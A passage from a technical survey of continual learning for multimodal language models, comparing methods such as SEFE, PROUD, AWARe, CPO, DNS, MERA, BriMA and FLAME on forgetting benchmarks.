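|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Attention matrices only | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Feed-forward blocks, without their last matrix | +30.5 | −2.1 |

Each layer of the language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately:

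$$\text{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big)$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gate and up matrices detect features, and the down matrix writes the result into the vector from which the model predicts the next token. Training only the gate and up matrices kept 96% of the learning and did about a tenth of the damage.

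Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the output. After training on counting, models with updated feed-forward blocks gave numbers a higher probability even when writing captions, and the larger this shift was, the more performance they lost on general benchmarks. Training only the attention matrices hardly changed the probability of numbers. The models also regained some of the lost general ability while learning the next skill, so at least part of it had remained in the weights.

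### Right answers in the wrong form

*CoIN*, the eight-task benchmark used for several of the adapter-selection results, gave early evidence of the same kind. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA with LoRA on the tasks below, in that order, and then on OCR-VQA. They scored every answer twice. The strict score compares the answer with the reference, including its format. For the content score, another language model grades only the information in the answer.

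| LLaVA | Strict score after learning | Strict score at the end | Content score after learning | Content score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 82.45 | 21.26 | 92 | 82 |
| TextVQA | 49.99 | 28.74 | 75 | 74 |
| ImageNet | 96.05 | 10.25 | 97 | 55 |
| GQA | 56.40 | 36.78 | 72 | 56 |
| VizWiz | 55.45 | 32.45 | 42 | 47 |
| Locating objects | 31.27 | 0.83 | 58 | 52 |
| VQAv2 | 62.20 | 42.50 | 75 | 58 |

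Averaged over all eight tasks, the strict score fell by 32.6 points and the content score by 10.9. Chen, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model mainly lost the ability to follow instructions. This explanation fits the ScienceQA and TextVQA results well, but on ImageNet the content score fell by 42 points, which is too much for format to explain.

Before training on these tasks, LLaVA averaged 7.1 on the strict score but 65.3 on content, so much of what it learned from them was how to phrase its answers. By the end of the sequence, its content score was 62.8, slightly below where it had started.

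*SEFE* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes superficial forgetting, in which a model loses the answer format, from essential forgetting, in which it loses knowledge. Suppose a question shows a frog (A) and a bat (B), asks which is a mammal, and tells the model to answer with the letter of the option. A model later trained on tasks with one-word answers may reply "bat", which is right but scores zero because of superficial forgetting. If it replies "A", it has kept the format but appears to have lost the knowledge, which is essential forgetting.

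Sometimes an answer is in the wrong format, and a grader has no way to tell whether the model knew the right one. In one reported case, a model that had just learned to locate objects answered an ordinary question with the coordinates of a bounding box.

Learning a new caption style can also lead a model to add false content. *Continual Instruction Tuning for Large Multimodal Models*, a 2023 study, trained a model on ordinary captions and then on captions of images that contain writing. The model began to describe writing on objects that had none.

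SEFE treats the two kinds of forgetting separately. For format, it rewrites 20% of each task's examples into four other styles, such as yes/no questions or short explanations, so that every task trains the model on more than one way of answering. For knowledge, it trains a new LoRA update $\Delta W=BA$ for each task, marks the 2% of entries with the largest absolute values, and merges the update into the model. During later tasks, it adds a penalty proportional to any change in the marked entries.

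| Final accuracy on CoIN (%) | LoRA | With varied formats | With varied formats and weight protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 54.05 | 74.45 | 75.35 |
| ImageNet | 41.25 | 39.30 | 83.10 |
| Locating objects | 0.85 | 7.05 | 16.75 |
| OCR-VQA (last task) | 64.30 | 47.80 | 66.25 |
| Average of all eight | 41.59 | 47.88 | 58.57 |

Almost all of the recovery on ScienceQA came from varied formats, and all of the recovery on ImageNet came from weight protection. The content scores in CoIN support this distinction for both tasks and are more convincing evidence for it than the averages. The averages also understate the effect of format because they include OCR-VQA, the last task, which the model had no time to forget and on which the rewritten data lowered accuracy. Over the seven earlier tasks, varied formats added 9.5 points.

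Format training helps much less when the method already protects old weights. Adding it to O-LoRA, which keeps the updates of different tasks orthogonal, raised the average only from 51.87% to 52.57%.

### Text-only skill

A question without an image skips the encoder and the projector, so only changes to the language model can affect the answer. The first such change usually comes before any continual learning, when developers train a text model to handle images. *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) reports that Llama 3 and Mistral lost accuracy on most text benchmarks after this training, with especially large drops in school mathematics (GSM8K) and science exam questions (ARC-Challenge). Restoring the original language weights sharply reduced accuracy on visual tasks.

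*Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (2024) trained nine language models with LLaVA's recipe. Five lost language ability and four gained some. Instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA 2 and Pythia lost little or none, perhaps because the text instructions they had already learned to follow resemble the ones used with images.

*Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) found that the choice of language model affected language reasoning more than the choice of visual training data did. Commonsense reasoning sometimes improved, and pictures can convey much of the knowledge it involves. These results come from a single round of visual training, so they do not show how text skill holds up over a long sequence of tasks.

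### Training only the projector

If the language model stays frozen, its answers to text-only prompts cannot change. In *Projector Subspace Optimization for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning*, Yu, Cheng and Zhang (2026) keep it frozen and train only the last linear layer of the projector. This layer has 16.8 million weights in the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, and their method, PROUD, updates it using 0.52 million trainable parameters per task.

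Small size is not what protects the old tasks. Every image passes through this layer, so a careless update moves the visual tokens of all of them. The advantage is that everything before the layer is frozen. An old photograph always produces the same input vectors $h$, and statistics collected during earlier tasks stay accurate. If training changes the layer's weights by $\Delta W$, each old visual token moves by $\Delta W h$, and the average squared movement is

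$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\Delta W h\rVert^2=\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Delta W\,C\,\Delta W^{\top}\right),\qquad C=\mathbb{E}\left[hh^{\top}\right]$$

The matrix $C$ takes up 64 MB and contains no images. For each new task, PROUD works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the new task's loss on a small sample.
2. Find the 128 input directions that promise the largest fall in this loss for a given movement of old tokens.
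3. Train the layer only along those directions, with a penalty on the movement of old tokens.
4. Merge the update into the layer and add the new task's images to $C$.

The second step weighs benefit against harm. In a simplified case where the directions are independent, it ranks each one by the squared gradient (the benefit) divided by the average squared input from old images (the harm). The figures here are invented.

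| Direction | Old images' average squared input | Gradient size | Benefit per unit of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

PROUD selects direction 2. A method that used only the gradient would select direction 1, which puts performance on old images most at risk, and one that only protected old images would select direction 3, where there is little to learn.

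In the ablation on UCIT, the six-task sequence used to test CRAM, every row trains the same projector layer, and all but the first two also penalise the movement of old tokens.

| How the final projector layer learns | Final accuracy (%) | Average change since learning each task |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no protection | 47.63 | −25.17 |
| All weights, no protection | 57.48 | −24.80 |
| 128 random directions | 65.40 | −7.31 |
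| 128 directions that old images hardly use | 61.01 | −1.67 |
| 128 directions with the steepest gradient | 67.89 | −3.96 |
| PROUD's 128 directions | 72.49 | −0.93 |
| All directions | 72.28 | −0.84 |

Without protection, training even this one layer causes severe forgetting. The last row suggests that the penalty on token movement accounts for most of the improvement, since allowing every direction gives nearly the same result. The choice of directions matters when the method can use only a few. The statistics on old images are essential in either case. When Yu, Cheng and Zhang removed them from PROUD, final accuracy dropped to 53.39%.

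The case against training the language model is weaker. With the same 0.52 million trainable parameters, updates to attention matrices in the language model or the vision encoder scored lower than updates to the projector. But that is very few parameters for a language model, and the test covered only one type of matrix. With 61 million trainable parameters in the language model, SEFE reached 66.54% on UCIT, six points below PROUD. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL, which also has seven billion parameters, O-LoRA in the language model reached 82.86%, only 1.3 points below PROUD's 84.17%.

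Methods that keep separate adapters and route inputs among them can also score higher than PROUD. The published UCIT scores of CRAM, SEARS and CoPre-MoE are one to two points above PROUD's. On CoIN the gap is much wider, with 70.27% for SEARS and 60.53% for PROUD. PROUD's advantage is that its final model is no larger than the original and doesn't need to choose an adapter for each input.

Freezing the language model does not by itself preserve answer format. On 48 test questions that asked for a time in words, such as "quarter", the model trained with unprotected LoRA used the wrong format in 43 answers, and PROUD used it in none. The unprotected LoRA appears to be the projector-only version from the ablation. If so, changing the visual tokens was enough to stop a frozen language model from following a text instruction.

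### Freezing the most active channels

AWARe protects part of the language model instead of all of it. Liao, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *AWARe*, run a few hundred examples of earlier tasks through the model and record how strongly each output channel of a layer responds. If $a_{ik}$ is the size of channel $k$'s response to example $i$, combined over all tokens, the channel's importance is

$$s_k=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{a_{ik}}{\lVert a_i\rVert}$$

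where $B$ is the number of examples and $\lVert a_i\rVert$ is the size of the whole layer's response, so that one unusually strong example cannot dominate. AWARe freezes the 30% of channels with the highest scores and trains the others. It applies this to the projector and to three of the four attention matrices in each layer, and leaves the rest of the language model frozen.

Researchers tested the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on one new task at a time. Retention is the average share of its original accuracy that the model keeps on four older question-answering datasets.

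| Method | IconQA (diagram questions): retention (%) | IconQA: accuracy (%) | COCO captions: retention (%) | COCO captions: CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 73.3 | 63.65 | 81.6 | 110.27 |
| AWARe | 98.4 | 86.92 | 94.2 | 120.94 |

The LoRA run on IconQA may have been poor, since DoRA, a close variant, reached 84.48% with a retention of 84.7%. Still, AWARe retained more than any of the seven alternatives to full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on IconQA reduced scores on the older datasets to nearly zero. A model that had only lost knowledge would still guess some answers correctly, so much of the drop probably came from a change in answer format, which the retention measure also counts as forgetting.

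Which channels AWARe freezes matters far more than how many. Freezing only the top 1% still gave 95.6% retention on IconQA, while freezing a random 30% gave about 82%. Freezing 90% prevented the model from learning the new task properly. When the feed-forward blocks were also trained, accuracy on the older datasets fell below 30% even with AWARe's protection, which agrees with the finding that those blocks cause most of the damage.

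On a sequence of five specialist subjects, from satellite images to finance, AWARe finished at 62.1% and LoRA at 53.0%. Average forgetting was 6.7 points with AWARe and 15.0 with LoRA. AWARe does need some old data, because it used 100 stored examples from each earlier task to update its importance scores. Liao and colleagues also tested AWARe on Qwen2.5-VL with seven billion parameters, and it again kept most of the model's general ability, but they did not run LoRA on that model.

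### When one model both reads and draws

Some models generate images as well as text, so further training of the shared weights must preserve both kinds of output. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues, 2026) studied Janus-Pro-7B, in which one language model handles text, questions about images and image generation. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on one ability and tested the others. The text targets were poetry, medical abstracts and Welsh, and the image targets were an anime style and line sketches.

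A single round of training did no detectable harm elsewhere. Training on Welsh reduced Welsh perplexity (lower means the model predicts the text better) from 40.7 to 9.6 and left the generated images almost unchanged. Training on anime images raised English perplexity only from 13.71 to 13.78.

The result was very different when they continued training the same adapter on a second and third target.

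| Perplexity | Welsh | Medical | General English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.7 |
| First order: Welsh | 9.56 | 12.07 | 12.2 |
| then anime images | 4,634 | 140.2 | 229.8 |
| then medical text | 40.80 | 8.67 | 12.1 |
| Second order: medical text | 40.77 | 8.67 | 11.9 |
| then anime images | 279,441 | 13,513 | 1,950 |
| then Welsh | 9.64 | 10.91 | 12.4 |

When the model was trained on text and then on images, it lost the ability to write. Asked to complete an English sentence, it produced only blank space, though it still drew in the new style. In the second order, it also got worse at answering questions about images. Its accuracy on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present in an image, fell from 86.8% to 81.9%.

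Text training after image training had the opposite effect. It restored general English and kept part or most of the anime style. But performance on Welsh returned to the level of the untrained model, and performance on medical text recovered only partly.

The loss during image training does not include text output, so nothing in it stops the model's text predictions from changing. Colasurdo and colleagues repeated the anime stage of the first order with an added penalty for departing from the original model's text predictions. English perplexity then ended at 13.5 instead of 229.8, and the model learned the style equally well. Welsh perplexity ended at 168.8 instead of 4,634, but this was still worse than before any training, because the original model was too weak in Welsh for its predictions to be a useful guide. Learning without Forgetting avoids this problem by using the model from just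 before the current task as the reference. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth was less effective than the penalty. Welsh perplexity still rose to 669, and the model learned much less of the style.

The missing penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because it was also missing in the single rounds that did no harm. Continued training of one adapter may be the cause, and merging each adapter into the model before starting a new one would test that. Both orders put image training in the middle, so they don't show whether a second text task would have done similar damage. The evidence comes from one model, mostly with one random seed, though a repeat of the image stage gave the same pattern.

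Very little of what the model learned from text helped with images. After the model was trained on Welsh text, pictures generated from Welsh prompts matched their descriptions better, but the improvement closed only 3% of the gap between Welsh and English prompts. A test of 28 Welsh questions about images was too small to be conclusive.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

All the training described so far is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers word for word. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. GRPO, a widely used version, samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

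*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) claims that reinforcement fine-tuning protects old abilities. *Taming the Implicit* (2026) supports this with qualifications. Over a sequence of multimodal tasks, reinforcement learning generally caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, while EWC and L2P did no better than supervised fine-tuning without protection. GRPO and RLOO preserved performance on old tasks well, but ReMax did not. The advantage also shrank when the tasks changed sharply. GRPO and RLOO lost little in most of the early stages but much more in some later ones.

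One explanation is that reinforcement learning works with answers the model already produces, so it can often improve the score while changing the model's outputs less than imitating someone else's wording would. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which forgetting increased with the difference between the original and trained models' output distributions.

Luo, Wang and colleagues objected in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (July 2026) that the favourable results came from old or narrow benchmarks. If a dataset is several years old, a model may have seen it during pretraining, which would make that skill easy to keep. Their benchmark, MRCL, has five tasks from datasets released between May and October 2025: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. Before training on these tasks, the model generally assigned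 lower probability to their correct answers than to those in the earlier benchmark.

They tested Qwen3-VL models with two, four and eight billion parameters. These are the averages for the four-billion-parameter model. GSPO is another reinforcement-learning algorithm, and CPO is their own method.

| Method | Accuracy after learning each task (%) | Accuracy at the end (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
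| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.77 | 40.30 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | 14.1 |
| CPO | 69.73 | 67.32 | 2.4 |

The paper's results contradict the idea that reinforcement learning is immune to forgetting, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that it forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. After GRPO, accuracy on navigation ended at 15.3%, below the model's 20.8% before training. Reinforcement learning still forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, and learning less does not explain the difference, because GSPO gained more on the new tasks and lost less afterwards. General ability also fell less. Across eleven other benchmarks, the original model averaged 59.5%, compared with 53.1% after GRPO and 44.9% after supervised fine-tuning.

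Luo and colleagues attribute the problem to the inputs on which these algorithms measure change. GRPO's optional KL penalty limits how far the model departs from its earlier answers, but only on questions from the new task. A model trained on financial charts can therefore stay close to its old behaviour on charts and still change completely on navigation. LwF has the same weakness when it distils on counting questions to protect answers about colour.

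What matters is the change on old questions, and they prove a bound for it:

$$\left|\eta_{\text{old}}-\eta_{\text{new}}\right|\le R\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

Here $\eta_{\text{old}}$ and $\eta_{\text{new}}$ are the average rewards on the old task before and after the new training, $R$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. The bound is loose for long answers. With rewards from 0 to 1 and a maximum length of 1,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 per token allows a drop of 0.22, and a divergence of 0.002 allows a drop of 1, the largest possible.

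They report that the KL penalty made new tasks harder to learn and did not consistently improve final accuracy across model sizes. For the four-billion-parameter model, however, it raised final accuracy by 3.7 points and cut the drop from 10.9 to 6.5, so a penalty on new questions can evidently give old tasks some protection.

CPO does not require old questions. After each task, it marks the weights that changed most, much as SEFE marks the largest entries of a LoRA update, and later penalises any change in them. Its theoretical justification starts with the divergence on old questions, which for small weight changes has the same form as EWC's penalty. It then uses the size of a weight's past change in place of its Fisher information, which takes more compute to calculate.

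That argument leads to a squared penalty, but this barely improved on GSPO alone, ending at 57.4% compared with 55.9%. A penalty on absolute changes reached 67.3%. A squared penalty is almost zero for very small changes, so thousands of protected weights can each drift a little. Protecting randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters as much as the form of the penalty.

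## Streams in which modalities are added, missing or replaced

In nearly all the experiments so far, every task used the same modalities. In practice, a hospital may start recording heart traces after a model is in use, or a microphone may fail halfway through a season.

Yu and colleagues classify streams by comparing each task's set of modalities with the previous task's set. The set can stay the same (modality-static), grow at every step (modality-increasing) or shrink at every step (modality-decreasing). In a modality-switching stream, each task drops at least one modality and adds at least one other.

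| Modalities over time | Example stream | EWC | Distillation | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | CLiMB's four image-and-text tasks | Covers every shared weight | The old model can process every new input | Stored examples are complete |
| More | Predicting death from vital signs and notes, then length of stay from those plus heart traces and scans | No importance scores for the new encoders | The old model can use only part of each new input | Stored examples lack the new modalities |
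| Fewer | Judging sentences about images, then classifying film reviews | Importance scores come from inputs with images | The old model receives inputs with no image | Stored examples keep the image encoder in use |
| Switching | Images, then video, then sound, then 3D point clouds | Only the shared layers matter to both tasks | The old model cannot process the new inputs | Stored examples are the only direct practice on old modalities |

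The new encoder has no EWC scores, but this does no direct harm because the old tasks never use it. The problem is in the shared layers, which must now process heart traces even though EWC measured the importance of their weights on data without any. Replay has a subtler problem when every stored patient has a blank heart trace and every new patient has a real one, because the model can then tell old examples from new ones by the blank alone. As a result, it may do badly on an old task when a trace is available.

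Papers often call a stream "modality-incremental" because the model can handle more modalities after each step. *Harmony* (2025), for example, adds one modality at a time, using data from that modality alone. Under Yu and colleagues' definitions, this is a switching stream, and the new inputs contain no data from earlier modalities for distillation to use.

*Modality-Inconsistent Continual Learning of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Pian, Deng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by distilling on text. Its stream consists of captioning and question answering for images, sound and video. Each modality has its own frozen encoder and its own projector, so forgetting comes mainly from changes in the shared language model. The paper's method, MoInCL, gives the old and new language models the same text-only instructions and penalises differences between their answers. When a modality returns with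 a different kind of task, MoInCL also generates practice material for the earlier task. For example, a model that has learned to caption images and is now learning to answer questions about them also practises captioning the new images.

MoInCL outperformed the other continual-learning methods it was tested against. But its text distillation guards against forgetting only indirectly, because a language model can keep its answers to written instructions while its response to visual tokens changes.

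### Matching new pairs without disturbing old ones

*Continual Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studies streams in which each step brings one pair of modalities. A model might first learn to match photographs with captions, then photographs with depth maps. The second step changes the photograph vectors but not the caption vectors, so the two can become misaligned.

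They start from frozen encoders that already place several modalities in one space, and train a single matrix per modality on top. Let $x$ be the frozen features of an old photograph and $y$ those of its caption. Their similarity is

$$s=(W_I x)^{\top}(W_T y)$$

where $W_I$ and $W_T$ are the trainable image and text matrices. If $G_I$ is the gradient for $W_I$ on the new pair, ordinary training subtracts $\eta G_I$, with $\eta$ the learning rate. Their method, DNS (dual-sided null space), subtracts $\eta\,\Delta W_I$ instead:

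$$\Delta W_I=G_I-P_T\,G_I\,P_I$$

$P_I$ projects onto the directions that old image features $x$ occupy, and $P_T$ onto the directions that old caption vectors $W_T y$ occupy. For an old photograph, $P_I x=x$, so

$$\Delta W_I\,x=(I-P_T)\,G_I\,x$$

The photograph's vector can therefore move only at right angles to every old caption vector. Suppose the old caption vectors all lie in the first two of three dimensions, and the ordinary update would move the photograph's vector by (0.3, 0.1, 0.2). DNS allows only (0, 0, 0.2), which leaves the photograph's dot product with every old caption unchanged. A stricter method could keep the vectors of old photographs fixed, but that would restrict learning further.

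If the new step changes only the image matrix, the old similarities stay exactly the same. If it changes both matrices of an old pair, the two movements can interact. For one update, the change in the table of old similarities is at most

$$\eta^2\,\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert Y\rVert\,\big(\lVert G_I\rVert+\lVert G_T\rVert\big)^2$$

where $X$ and $Y$ hold the old image and text features. Without projection, the change would generally be proportional to $\eta$, which is much larger when $\eta$ is small.

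This guarantee assumes linear layers, exact projections and one plain gradient step. Over $K$ similar steps, the leftover term can grow by a factor of $K^2$. Liu and colleagues also approximate the projections and train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient after DNS has projected it. This rescaling can restore some of the movement that DNS removed, so the experiments are a better guide than the bound to how DNS performs.

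The test stream had 11 steps drawn from seven datasets. Its modality pairs included video and sound, touch and text, and photographs and infrared images. The table shows results for two sets of pretrained encoders, averaged over ten runs. "Change" is the average change in results on earlier data after further training. DER++ uses replay, and CILA combines contrastive learning with distillation.

| Method | LanguageBind: accuracy (%) | Change | LanguageBind: recall at 10 (%) | Change | ImageBind: accuracy (%) | Change |
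|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 51.86 | −15.71 | 36.02 | −10.19 | 47.32 | −5.72 |
| EWC | 54.03 | −13.45 | 38.14 | −7.71 | 48.34 | −4.82 |
| Gradient Episodic Memory | 60.15 | −4.98 | 41.24 | −4.12 | 40.98 | −9.75 |
| DER++ | 55.86 | −10.45 | 36.50 | −9.58 | 47.40 | −4.71 |
| CILA | 59.30 | −2.63 | 40.48 | −1.09 | 50.73 | −3.20 |
| DNS | 64.07 | −0.09 | 42.44 | −3.00 | 52.52 | −0.02 |

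DNS almost eliminated forgetting in classification and had the best accuracy and recall with both sets of encoders. But in retrieval with LanguageBind, it lost 3.0 points on earlier data, more than CILA did. The rankings could not have changed if the old similarities had stayed the same, so the approximations in DNS evidently altered them. EWC and DER++ helped only a little. The gradient check of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato worked well with LanguageBind, but with ImageBind it did worse than no protection.

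### MERA: merge, then realign

A multimodal language model can gain a modality by adding an encoder and a projector. Training the language model to use them, however, changes the model that the older projectors depend on. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Merge then Realign*, call the resulting mismatch misalignment and distinguish it from forgetting inside the language model. Their method, MERA, handles each new modality as follows:

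1. Train the new projector and the language model on the new modality in the usual way.
2. Average the language model's weights with those from before this stage. Keep every encoder and projector as it is.
3. Freeze the language model and the encoders, then retrain all the projectors on a random 1% or 10% of the data from every modality so far.

At stage $i$, the newly trained weights get a share of $1/i$ in the average, as in ZSCL's running mean, so the language model keeps half of its change at the second stage and a quarter at the fourth. This limits forgetting, but the old projectors still suit the language model from before the stage. The new projector suits the model as it was before averaging, so even the newest modality needs realigning.

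Zhang and colleagues tested MERA on a model with eight billion parameters, which learned captioning and question answering for images, video, sound and point clouds, in that order and in reverse. They divided each score by the score of a separate model trained on that modality alone. This is a safer reference than joint training when modalities differ greatly. In image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, *Modality-Incremental Learning with Disjoint Relevance Mapping Networks for Image-based Semantic Segmentation* (2024) reports that joint training on all the sensors gave worse results than using a separate module for each sensor. *MILE* (2026), a later segmentation method, cites this result as a sign of how hard it is for a single model to handle such different inputs.

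After learning all four modalities, MERA with 10% of the data reached 99.84% of the separate models' performance on the first three, averaged over both modality orders. With 1% of the data, it reached 95.41%. The next table averages over the stages instead and shows the results of adding the realigning step to other methods.

| Score on earlier modalities (% of separate models) | Images first | With realigning | Point clouds first | With realigning |
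|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 59.76 | 87.92 | 48.96 | 71.90 |
| Replay with 10% of old data | 77.52 | 91.73 | 51.90 | 75.61 |
| EWC | 74.93 | 94.47 | 68.01 | 91.03 |
| PathWeave | 86.85 | 93.07 | 80.09 | 82.49 |
| Merging (MERA when realigned) | 90.29 | 101.00 | 70.00 | 93.42 |

Realigning helped every method. The language model stays frozen during realignment, so much of the lost ability must have been recoverable without changing it. Misalignment may not have caused the whole loss, because retrained projectors could also compensate for some forgetting in the language model. Realigned EWC scored within 2.4 points of MERA when point clouds came first, so merging is not the only way to protect the language model.

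"Nearly lossless" fairly describes the final 99.84%, but the average in the reverse order was 93.42%, so some earlier stages were worse. The scores above 100% mean that later modalities sometimes helped earlier ones. On the fourth modality, all methods reached between 86% and 96% of a separate model's score, and MERA was near the top. The results come from single runs with one language model.

The comparison with PathWeave also needs care because Zhang and colleagues gave it a more demanding test than its original one. PathWeave, from *LLMs Can Evolve Continually on Modality for X-Modal Reasoning* (2024), adds adapters for each modality, and the original test removed the newer adapters when evaluating an older modality. Zhang and colleagues left them in place so that the model could still handle tasks that combine modalities.

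### BriMA: filling in missing features

The missing modalities can also vary from one example to the next within a task. A simple approach is to replace each missing modality with a dummy input, as *Reconstruct before Query* (2024) does for images and text. *DeLo* (2026) uses the same dummy inputs in a stream where the model cannot store old data and is not given the task label at test time.

*Efficient Prompting for Continual Adaptation to Missing Modalities* (2025) treats each combination of available modalities as a separate domain. Sound, video and text give $2^3-1=7$ combinations, but ten modalities would give 1,023, too many to learn one by one.

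Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BriMA*, estimate the missing features instead. Their model scores gymnastics and figure-skating routines from video, sound and written commentary, any of which may be absent. If a routine has no sound, BriMA works as follows:

1. Compare the routine's available features with those of stored routines and find the most similar ones.
2. Average the sound features of those routines, giving more weight to closer matches.
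3. Use a small network to predict a correction, based on the available features, the average and a learned vector for the missing modality.
4. Add the correction to the average and score the routine.

Training minimises $\lVert\bar z+\Delta z-z\rVert^2$, where $\bar z$ is the average, $\Delta z$ is the correction and $z$ is the true feature. This requires examples that have sound, which is hidden from the model.

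BriMA also changes what it stores and how often it replays it. It sorts routines by predicted score, divides them into ten groups and picks complete examples from each, so that the memory covers good and bad performances. It then replays an example more often if its reconstructed features are inaccurate or if the model's score for it has moved:

$$q_i=\tfrac12\lVert\tilde z_i-z_i\rVert^2+\tfrac12\left|\hat y_i^{\text{new}}-\hat y_i^{\text{old}}\right|$$

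Here $\tilde z_i$ is the reconstructed feature, and $\hat y_i^{\text{old}}$ and $\hat y_i^{\text{new}}$ are the old and current predicted scores.

However, complete examples could become scarce. If each of the three modalities were independently missing from half the routines, only about one routine in eight would have all three. Each gymnastics task has 40 training routines, so about five would be complete.

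The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true scores, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for random guessing. The percentages are the share of modality data that is missing. MER, like DER++, uses replay.

| Method | Gymnastics, 10% | Gymnastics, 50% | Skating (Fis-V), 50% | Skating (FS1000), 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.599 | 0.422 | 0.483 | 0.665 |
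| EWC | 0.605 | 0.349 | 0.461 | 0.635 |
| LwF | 0.545 | 0.342 | 0.349 | 0.583 |
| DER++ | 0.665 | 0.452 | 0.562 | 0.668 |
| MER | 0.722 | 0.594 | 0.425 | 0.627 |
| BriMA | 0.746 | 0.659 | 0.634 | 0.698 |

With half the data missing, EWC and LwF did worse than fine-tuning with no protection against forgetting on all three datasets. Both preserve what the old model learned from incomplete inputs, including its mistakes, which may explain the drop. Replay was safer but inconsistent. MER came second on gymnastics but fell below fine-tuning on both skating datasets. BriMA was best on all three, though its lead was small on FS1000, the dataset with the most training videos per score. Joint training with complete data reached 0.849 on gymnastics, so missing data and sequential training together still lowered performance substantially.

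With 10% of the gymnastics data missing, removing the reconstruction module lowered the correlation from 0.746 to 0.640. Removing only the similar stored routines lowered it to 0.699. The ablation is less informative about the other parts because the results without the learned correction are identical to those without the special replay for three of the four gymnastics events, which suggests a reporting error.

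### FLAME: separate additions for each clinical task

*FLAME* (Han, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) avoids forgetting by never changing the parts of the model that an earlier task uses. The model makes clinical predictions from combinations of vital signs, notes and images. Each modality has its own router, which sends that modality's data to a few experts from a shared pool. A new combination of modalities therefore does not require a new kind of router.

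For each new task, FLAME does the following:

1. Freeze everything from earlier tasks and attach a new matrix, initially all zeros, to each expert weight matrix.
2. Train these additions along with new routers and a new output layer. If a modality is new, add an encoder for it.
3. Compress each addition to a low-rank matrix, of rank 32 in the main tests, and freeze it.

For a task learned at stage $\tau$, an expert's weights are

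$$W(\tau)=W^{(0)}+\sum_{j=1}^{\tau}W^{(j)}$$

where $W^{(0)}$ comes from the initial training and $W^{(j)}$ is the compressed addition from stage $j$. The second task uses the first two additions and ignores the third, so learning a third task cannot affect it. The model must know which task it faces, but a hospital system would normally know whether it is predicting death or length of stay.

Compression works because the data sent to an expert vary in relatively few directions. In the trained experts, fewer than 20 of 128 directions carried 90% of the output's energy (its average squared size), and fewer than 40 carried 99%. The weight matrices were close to full rank, so compressing them without looking at the data would have seemed much riskier.

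With FLAME, every task stayed within 0.01 AUROC of its first score across four sequences of intensive care and breast imaging tasks. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Later additions are not used in predictions for earlier tasks, so the small differences probably come from compression. Sequential fine-tuning lost only 0.03–0.05 AUROC on the earliest tasks, so this is a fairly mild test of forgetting. LoRA and Lifelong-PT, a method that adds new experts for each task, retained performance about as well as FLAME.

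### What the methods have to store

These methods differ widely in what they keep from earlier training. The sizes below assume four bytes per number, 20 KB per JPEG and, for DNS, vectors with 1,024 entries.

| Method | Kept for later stages | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| DNS | Two matrices of feature statistics per modality | 59 MB for seven modalities |
| MERA, 1% | 3,250 examples after four modalities | 22 MB for the images alone |
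| MERA, 10% | 32,500 examples after four modalities | 216 MB for the images alone |
| BriMA | Features of 50 routines | 32 MB |
| FLAME | Compressed additions to the encoders | 32 MB, growing to 96 MB |

DNS needs no old examples, and its storage grows with the number of modalities, not the number of steps. MERA's sample grows with the data, but the finished model is no larger or slower than an ordinary one. MERA took 15% longer to train than sequential fine-tuning, while PathWeave took 53% longer and needed more than three times as long to generate each token. BriMA stores few examples, but each takes up about 645 KB, as much as 32 small JPEGs. Its training took over three times as long as fine-tuning.

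Han and colleagues report that FLAME stores five to fifteen times fewer encoder parameters than fine-tuning, EWC or LoRA. Its count rises from 8 million to 24 million over the sequence, while fine-tuning stays at 109 million and LoRA reaches 125 million. But LoRA's figure appears to include a frozen base model of about 109 million parameters. If so, LoRA itself would add only about 16 million, fewer than FLAME's 24 million.
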